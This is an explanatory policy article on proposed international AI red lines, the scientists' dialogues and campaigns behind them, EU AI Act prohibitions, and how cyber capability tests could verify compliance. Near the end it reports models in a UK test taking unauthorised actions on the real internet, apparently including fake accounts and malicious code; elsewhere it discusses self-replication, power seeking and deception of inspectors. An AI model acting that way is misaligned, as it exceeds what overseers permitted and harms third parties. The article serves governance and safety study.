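# International red lines for AI development and a body to verify them

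## Where the proposal comes from and the terms it uses

International red lines for artificial intelligence (AI) are limits that governments would agree never to cross or let their companies cross. A red line can restrict what AI systems do, what they are able to do, or what people use them for. Examples would be a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on building a system that can copy itself across the internet without permission. Since 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists has argued for such limits and for a way to check that states keep them. Former heads of state and former UN officials have since joined them.

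Under the proposal, governments would agree on the limits. National institutes that test advanced AI models would tell one another about the risks they find and align their tests so that results are comparable across countries. An international body that is open to all states, not only those with large AI companies, would then coordinate standards and verify compliance.

### The basic terms

The proposal mainly concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit, covers mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It leaves out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the most capable models change over time, a rule about frontier models applies to a different set each year.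 The category also excludes narrow models that could be dangerous, such as one trained on genetic sequences.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is useful for monitoring rivals because large amounts of it require chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide.

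Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model without repeating the training. They are much easier to hide than chips, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall but has no way to count the copies of a file.

An AI safety institute is a national body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United States and the United Kingdom formed the first ones around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how a well-connected group of Chinese experts then built a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a coalition of institutions rather than a government agency. In July 2025, a Chinese official confirmed for the first time that the institutions had founded it with government support, according to Concordia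 AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China.

Verification is the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. This confidence falls short of proof. Arms inspectors have long accepted that limit and try to make cheating so hard to hide that few would risk it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four kinds of technical work and rates verification research and written protocols as easier for rival states to share than infrastructure or model evaluations. This is a slight problem for the proposal, whose first practical step is common testing. The British and American institutes have run joint tests, as has an international network of institutes in a pilot exercise, but these institutes belong to friendly governments.

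### Five meetings of scientists

The proposal took shape at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists started: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting to 18–20 October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The meeting's statement came out on 31 October, just before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nineteen signatories, including an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

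Two demands in the Oxford statement have lasted. As *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes it, the signatories wanted red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and all its copies. They also wanted developers to have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines. They were less specific about international measures. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces their call for governments to "rein in reckless competition" and create an international coordination process, but they did not name an institution to run it.

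The list of red lines came after Oxford, from a meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advocates prohibiting the development of systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, signed for the first time. So did the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' impression and not a commitment by the officials.

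The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with machinery. Its sessions covered early-warning thresholds (levels of capability, set below a red line, that trigger stricter testing), safety institutes and verification. The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, has three parts:

- Emergency preparedness: agreements and institutions through which states' safety authorities could coordinate on AI risks, with incident reporting and contingency plans.
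- Safety assurance: frontier developers must demonstrate to their own national authorities that what they build or deploy will not cross red lines such as Beijing's.
- Verification: more money for safety research, and for research into ways of checking the safety claims of developers and of states.

The Venice statement was the first to give the international body a role and some leverage. The body would begin by coordinating. Over time it could set standards for verification methods, and states could enforce compliance on one another through incentives and penalties, such as making access to their markets depend on it. The signatories added that this would not be enough in the long run. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; the director of Singapore's AI safety institute; and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic.

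In Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, according to IDAIS's summary, the scientists asked the international community to set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" (things that no AI system may ever do), with the support of an international body "to coordinate on standards and verification". They also wanted governments to require safety evaluations from developers, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. Finally, they asked for research into systems that are safe by design.

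The Beijing statement would have banned building systems that *can* do certain things, whereas the Shanghai statement concerned things that systems must never *do*, which an inspector would need different evidence to verify. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, found much of it familiar but noticed a new urgency. Earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, while this one described systems that already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

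The day after the meeting ended, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a "global AI cooperation organization", tentatively based in Shanghai. It is separate from the scientists' body. Its announced aims were innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, and did not include verification.

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, focused on a nearer threat. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people outside government with very little capacity would be able to mount some cyberattacks that had previously required the resources of a state. Biological misuse would follow more slowly. The full text, which Tsinghua University (2026) published in Chinese and English, contains neither the phrase "red line" nor a request for a new international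 body. The signatories wanted the leading AI jurisdictions, above all the United States and China, to build their own capacity to evaluate models for cyber and biological risk. They also wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay. They called for a "legal compact" to establish these thresholds because they did not think voluntary commitments were sufficient.

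London seems to be work on the stage that has to come first, since states without evaluators of their own have little to standardise or verify. It could also be read as a retreat from Shanghai's ambitions, but the signatories still named loss of control among the risks ahead. They also explained that release needs attention beforehand because a developer cannot take back a frontier model's weights after publishing them.

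None of the five statements binds a state. They are good evidence that prominent scientists on both sides of the US–China rivalry can agree on a text, but weaker evidence of agreement across the field, because the same people keep signing, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, who signed all five.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

By 2025 the idea had begun to spread beyond these meetings. That March, the World Economic Forum (2025) published a case for "behavioural red lines" that drew on the Beijing list and separated harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign that turned the idea into a demand on governments, began on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, lead the campaign, and the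 executive director of Russell's centre at Berkeley is a co-organiser.

More than 200 people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The organisers have since counted more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations. The signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia; a former president of the UN General Assembly; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the international body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as a company. Many of the IDAIS scientists also signed, so the two efforts do not represent independent bodies of opinion.

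The text is short and endorses no particular red line. The organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They are firmer about the form of a treaty, which they would build on three pillars:

- a clear list of prohibitions;
- verification mechanisms that are robust and open to audit;
- an independent body, established by the parties, to oversee implementation.

National governments would write the prohibitions into their own law, license advanced systems and punish violations. The organisers suggest giving the technical checking to a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. They also see a role in this work for the existing network of safety institutes.

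The signatories want an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. To support this date, the organisers cite the pace of AI development, including a forecast in which the median expert expected AI systems able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own by 2027. But the organisers' timetable ends in December 2026 with either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement from a group of willing states that launches negotiations. Governments could follow this timetable exactly and still have no treaty by the deadline. When the call was launched, Transformer judged that it was unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition.

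The campaign has since held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six concerns came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. One workshop, a London meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, led to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The agreement across workshops is encouraging, but people who come to a workshop on red lines have mostly accepted the premise already, and the hosts were the same each time.

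### Why the limits would need checks

Suppose two rival states both host frontier developers, and both fear a model that could help a small group make a pathogen. If one state forbids its companies to build such a model and the other does not, the first gives up a commercial and perhaps a military advantage, and the other's companies build the model anyway. Each state might accept the limit if it were sure its rival was keeping to it, but has little reason to accept it on trust. The Global Call for AI Red Lines makes a similar argument about companies, which could escape strict rules by moving to a laxer country and so set off a "race to the bottom".

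How strongly this applies depends on the red line. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they set up no inspections. Neither side gives up much by keeping that agreement. By contrast, a state that cheats on a limit on offensive cyber capability gains something it wants. Loss of control falls between these two cases. A government that builds a system it cannot control endangers itself as well, which should make it careful, but it may sincerely believe that its own system is safe. Some advocates reject the competitive framing. In a March 2026 declaration published by The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders, Nobel laureates and AI experts called it an illusion that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They may be right, but a government that disagrees will still want to know what its rival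 is doing.

The case for a verified agreement therefore depends on several things being true together:

1. Negotiators can word a limit so precisely that two hostile governments would judge the same case alike.
2. Tests can show that a model has crossed the limit, or is close to it, even when its developer would rather they did not.
3. Institutes in different countries can rely on one another's results.
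4. States will give an international body enough access and authority to do its work.
5. Inspectors can check the AI work that a state has reported, known as declared development, without carrying off model weights or trade secrets.
6. Someone can find undeclared development, the work that a state has not reported, while there is still time to act.
7. The states with leading developers join, and crossing a line costs them more than it gains.

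Even good monitoring of declared data centres can fail to prevent forbidden work if nobody can find undeclared development, because closer inspection gives a cheating state more reason to do that work elsewhere.

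## What the red lines would forbid

Two hostile governments can judge a case alike only if they agree on what kind of thing a red line restricts, because that determines what counts as evidence. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* both sort red lines into two groups, uses by people and behaviour by AI systems. These groups are too broad for an inspector, because many of the "behaviours" on advocates' lists are abilities, which a system can have without using them, and some newer proposals would restrict research. The table therefore distinguishes four kinds of limit, using cyberattacks as the example for each.

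| Limit on | Example | What an inspector looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No one may direct an AI system to attack a power grid | Orders, contracts and logs of what people asked the system to do |
| Behaviour | No AI system may break into a computer without its owner's permission, even if a user asks | Records of what systems did, and tests of how they act under pressure or trickery |
| Capability | No AI system may be able to break into a well-defended network by itself | Tests in which experts try to get the model's best performance |
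| Development | No one may train a model for attacking networks | Data centres, training runs, datasets and research staff |

Examining an AI model reveals little about whether anyone has broken a limit on how it is used, since the same model can defend a network or attack it. Governments usually enforce such limits by punishing people after they break them.

A limit on an AI system's behaviour has to hold in every situation. If an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, it must refuse even when its owner tells it to or someone writes a prompt designed to get around its safety training. A long record without violations doesn't prove that it will always refuse. *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot show that their models would always obey such a limit.

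A model with a forbidden capability breaks a capability limit as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone has misused it. Such a limit gives more protection if someone steals the weights, but it also forbids models that defenders want for finding software flaws. Limits on development are the only kind that inspectors can check before a dangerous system exists, but they also stop research that would have turned out harmless.

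### The five Beijing lines

Of the five "red lines in AI development" that IDAIS listed in March 2024, three concern what a system can do, one concerns what it does, and one concerns its effect on its users. None forbids a kind of research or training, even though the list refers to development.

The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". This limits a capability but makes an exception that depends on human conduct, so an inspector would need to know both what the system can do and what people had approved. "Able" is also ambiguous, because a model may have the skill to copy its weights to a rented server but lack the network access to do it. If "able" refers to skill, the developer has to keep that skill out of the model, whereas if it refers to opportunity, securely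 restricting the model's access is enough. Copying is also routine, because an agent that starts ten helpers running on the same weights has, in a sense, copied itself ten times.

Under the rule on power seeking, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This is hard to apply, mainly because "unduly" is vague. It might cover a persuasive answer, or an agent's attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests defining the offence as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is easier to test, but "substantially" is also vague, and the definition would catch an office assistant that rents extra servers on its employer's instructions. The article also suggests a list of special cases, which might include acquiring passwords, money or computers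 that nobody granted. Inspectors could apply such a list more easily, but a system might gain power in some way that the list omits.

The red line on weapons concerns systems that might "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". In practice this is a capability limit, and testers would compare what people can do with and without the model. The result depends heavily on who is tested, since a model that helps a chemistry student a great deal may be no help to a weapons laboratory. The World Economic Forum article raises a similar concern, that the effectiveness of advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The wording does not specify which actors to test, and "design" does not cover obtaining materials or building the weapon. The line also rules out violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but those treaties bind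 states, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to violate one.

The cyberattack line, another capability limit, rules out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage. It is more concrete than the others because it specifies an outcome, but it gives no figure for "serious". It is also unclear whether an attack is autonomous when a person picks the target and the model does everything else. Existing models may already cross the line. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), a statement by leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission, referred to AI systems recently "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". If a strict reading outlaws existing models, states must either withdraw them or loosen the limit.

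The deception line protects the tests for the other four. It would forbid any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. The wording does not require intent, so it might cover a system that misled its testers only because their test was poor. A more basic problem is that the scientists set the limit at consistent deception, which is the hardest kind to detect. A system that fully crosses this line looks compliant, and inspectors will mostly catch systems that deceive them only some of the time.

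IDAIS again put the burden of proof on developers, and suggested they meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This lets a regulator refuse permission when in doubt. It does not remove the ambiguity, because American and Chinese regulators could still disagree about what a developer had to prove.

### Human approval when AI does the research

The replication line has become the most pressing of the five, because AI systems now do much of their developers' research. Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

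Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes self-improvement as a spectrum and objects to treating it as something a company either does or does not do (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

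The Beijing line covers the whole spectrum, since it counts the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as self-improvement. Human approval and assistance therefore separate ordinary work from a breach. If a person has to approve every change, research stops, because agents make more changes than anyone can read. If one approval covers a whole project, a director could sign a single form and the system could then build two successors within months and still meet the approval requirement. "Assistance" is stricter than "approval", because it implies that people must do part of the work and so rules out full automation even when somebody has authorised it.

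Approval probably has to happen at a few fixed points, such as before a large training run and before a new model starts work on its successor. The person approving would need the power to refuse, enough time, and evidence written by someone or something other than the model under review.

Amodei's proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An inspector could check compliance by comparing the date training ended with the date the company first used the model to improve another. But the wait would end whether or not anyone had understood the model, so it would not amount to approval.

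A waiting period may not slow research much either. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement adds little evidence.

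Others want a stricter limit on development. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Negotiators would still have to decide where on Amodei's spectrum the limit begins.

### The Global Call's examples

The Global Call for AI Red Lines offers ten examples, twice as many as there are Beijing lines. Six of them restrict uses:

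- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical nuclear command decisions;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that let users believe they are talking to a human;
- sexual abuse material involving children, and hidden manipulation of minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

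The other four, which the organisers class as behaviours, cover cyberattack agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. The list omits power seeking and deception, the two Beijing lines that are hardest to define or detect.

In these four examples, it makes a large difference whether the red line forbids development or deployment. The weapons example forbids deployment, so a company could build such a model and keep it for internal use, where a thief might still steal the weights. The example on systems that people cannot shut down forbids development, which would require inspectors to look inside laboratories. The organisers forbid both for self-replication. In that example they also write "significantly improving" where the Beijing scientists wrote "improve", and they drop the requirement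 of human assistance, so a company could automate its research completely if somebody authorised it.

The cyber example is unusually specific. One of its tests is whether a system systematically finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This is close to what people fear, but the result also depends on the defenders. The same model could cross the line one year and no longer cross it the next, after companies had improved their patching.

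The organisers chose examples that they thought could win broad international agreement, and governments have already endorsed some of them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Such recommendations do not bind states, however, and agreement in principle on surveillance and weapons does not guarantee agreement about a particular system. The organisers mention the more recent case of Anthropic, whose $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the company refused to lift those limits.

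### How the EU turns a prohibition into law

The European Union has gone furthest in turning red lines into binding text. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, as Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. With various conditions and exceptions, they are:

- harmful manipulation through subliminal or deceptive techniques;
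- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- real-time biometric identification in public places by the police.

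All eight prohibitions concern what people sell or do, and none limits a system's ability to make a weapon or escape control. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers little of the Beijing list, but it shows how legislators word a prohibition and add new ones.

In 2026 EU lawmakers amended the AI Act to ban the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification"). The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment, from November 2025, included neither prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member governments, proposed the ban in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent. The two reached a deal on 7 May, according to the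 European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

The final wording, which Jarovsky (2026) reproduces in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, is much tighter than anything in the Beijing statement. The European ban on intimate images covers "realistic" material showing an "identifiable natural person" without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The Beijing statement uses only one adjective to define the approval an AI system would need to copy itself.

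The legislators also had to deal with general-purpose image generators, which can make such pictures even though they weren't designed to. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A company may therefore sell a model that can make such pictures if its safeguards are good enough. Negotiators could treat dangerous capabilities that have legitimate uses the same way, though they would then have to argue over what counts as "reasonable".

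The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines that explain what the ban means. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began to apply, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short a time to judge the law by, but it does show that even a clearly worded ban needs enforcement.

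A treaty would probably take longer than nine months. The EU has a legislature that can bind its members and a court that can settle what "reasonable" means. Its governments also had no interest in protecting nudification apps, whereas some governments want AI for cyber operations.

### Are the lines too vague to bind anyone?

The World Economic Forum article sets three tests for a good red line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across places and times. The Global Call adds that inspectors must be able to verify compliance. The Forum article includes "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" among its candidates but notes that it is hard to define clearly. It also expresses doubt about its candidates on defamation and discrimination, because the law on both varies between countries.

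The tests can conflict. Almost everyone rejects help with a biological weapon, but such help is hard to measure, and nobody finds some of the more easily measured quantities unacceptable in themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared capability limits for frontier developers, based on a single number. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the number reflects how well a model predicts text it has never seen, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models below 0.8, the range in which Pachocki believes transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge. A limit of 0.75, for example, would be precise if every developer used the same secret test text. But it would not identify the harm it is meant to prevent, and a government might reasonably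 ask why 0.75 is forbidden and 0.76 is not.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The purpose is easy to understand, but they offer no unit for measuring intelligence.

Critics of the red lines campaign have focused on this lack of detail. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the Global Call for leaving the hard part, defining the lines, to governments. Fauchet (2026), who supports a global agreement in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, also asks exactly what the limits are and how anyone would measure them. Vague limits do more harm than weak ones in a treaty between rivals, because each side can read a word like "unduly" in its own favour and accuse the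 other of cheating, and developers can reinterpret it whenever a new model comes close to the limit.

Advocates reply that a short political agreement can come first, with technical annexes that experts update later. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general commitments for later agreements to fill in. This order makes sense because technical limits go out of date quickly. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and a treaty that set its limit at that level would have banned systems that proved fairly harmless. Fauchet expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two.

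The Chemical Weapons Convention has a broad prohibition in its main text and lists of chemicals in an annex, which the parties can change without renegotiating the treaty. The convention entered into force in 1997, but its members first agreed to add chemicals to the lists only in 2019, after a nerve agent attack in England. An AI treaty with similar annexes would need a far quicker procedure for changing them.

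So far, governments have produced short political texts that contain no prohibitions. The leaders' call of September 2026 asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it named no thresholds. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by technical standards, but it doesn't list any forbidden systems either. The reply to the vagueness objection works only if the first agreement names what it forbids, so that the experts have something to define, and specifies who may change the annexes.

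### Redrafting the replication line

At least one of the Beijing lines can be worded so that compliance can be checked. *AI governance through global red lines* recommends starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the grey area between them. For the replication line, it is clearly acceptable for an agent to start fifty helpers on its developer's own servers, and clearly unacceptable for it to copy its weights to a rented server that nobody knew about.

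A first attempt might forbid a model to move its weights off the developer's sites, or to start a large training run, without permission. It fails on a case in the grey area. Suppose that an agent designs the whole run and an employee only presses the start button. The model has not started anything, so the rule does not apply. The simplest repair is to require permission whoever starts the run. The following text is an illustration and not a proposal by any government or campaign:

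> No person or AI system may begin a training run above the annex threshold, or move a covered model's weights out of a registered site, until an authorised person has approved that particular run or move.

The annex would hold the details that are likely to change. For example:

- A covered model is one whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counting every stage.
- The threshold for a run is 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs that contribute to the same model within 90 days count as one. The 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example would need six times the threshold.
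- An authorised person is someone whom the developer has named to the national AI safety institute, who can refuse, and who has read a test report that the developer's models did not write.
- An approval names one run or one destination and lapses after 30 days.

An inspector would compare a list of large training runs with a list of approvals, and any run without an approval would be a breach. Two hostile governments looking at the same lists should reach the same answer, because they would not have to decide how much of the work the AI had done or what "explicit" means.

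The redraft is more precise, but it replaces the limit the Beijing scientists wanted on what systems can do with a licensing rule for developers, and a careless official could approve full self-improvement under it. Companies that publish their weights would need approval each time, which they would resist. The rule also does not cover improvements that need no large run, such as better tools or instructions for an existing model, or a model that has the skill to steal its own weights but has not yet done so. Someone has to test the model to detect that skill, because a list of approvals will not show it.

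## Testing whether a model has crossed a red line

To find out whether a model could steal its own weights, testers have to let it try. They can build a sealed imitation of a data centre, tell the model to get its weights out, and record how far it gets. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when people try to get its best performance. It reveals little about whether the model would do this unprompted. To investigate that, testers can use a test of conduct, which gives the model some other job and an opportunity to misbehave.

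In its Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS made these tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Governments agree on a red line.
2. Experts set an early-warning threshold below it.
3. The developer tests its models regularly. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing.
4. For a model above the threshold, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use.
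5. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A state could also require experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
6. After release, people and software keep watching the model, and automatic checks shut it down if it runs in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so a model stays off the market if its test is inconclusive. The scientists wanted "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". They warned that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, which means good test results would not be enough.

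### An early warning for cyberattacks

An early-warning test for the Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks should be easier than carrying out a seriously damaging attack, but hard enough that passing it suggests a model is getting close to that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already had a test of about this difficulty. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the attack as 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. If governments had made completing this attack an early-warning threshold, the stricter rules would have begun to apply that month.

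Some companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Before releasing the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. This is close to the Venice approach, since the company took precautions before it had proof of danger.

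One way to measure how far the threshold should be below the red line is in months of warning. About seven months passed between the April result and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a much better defended network. AISI spent five of those months building that network, so preparing the next test took most of the warning time, before anyone could have written or reviewed a safety case. Either the threshold has to be lower than The Last Ones, or institutes need the harder tests ready in advance. But a lower threshold would put more harmless models through the expensive steps.

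### The Zero Energy test

AISI published the result on 1 December 2026. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find, because its purpose is to test whether a model can discover one by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

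*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the defences, which include separate systems for corporate staff, administrators and researchers, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. Each model started on an attacking computer with no login for the company's systems. The testers told it only to gain administrative control of the research network.

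| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

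The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, which is reasonable in a capability evaluation because a thief who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection. The software lacked recent security updates, and the testers had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

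The most awkward condition came from an error in the network's settings, which let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login, but in effect they began as intruders with a foothold. A government accused of breaking a treaty on this evidence would point to the error. In the next version, AISI plans to test models separately with and without that foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

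Other conditions made the models look weaker than they might be. Thesis9 notes that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and more time, better tools or a human helper could improve performance. The token budget also matters a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, at least half would have counted as failures. Two institutes without a common test protocol could therefore test the same model honestly and get different results.

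### A test that reached a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AISI was measuring models' cyber capability on two ranges, with internet access on and safeguards off, when it accidentally learned about their conduct too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of these runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond what the testers had permitted. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%.

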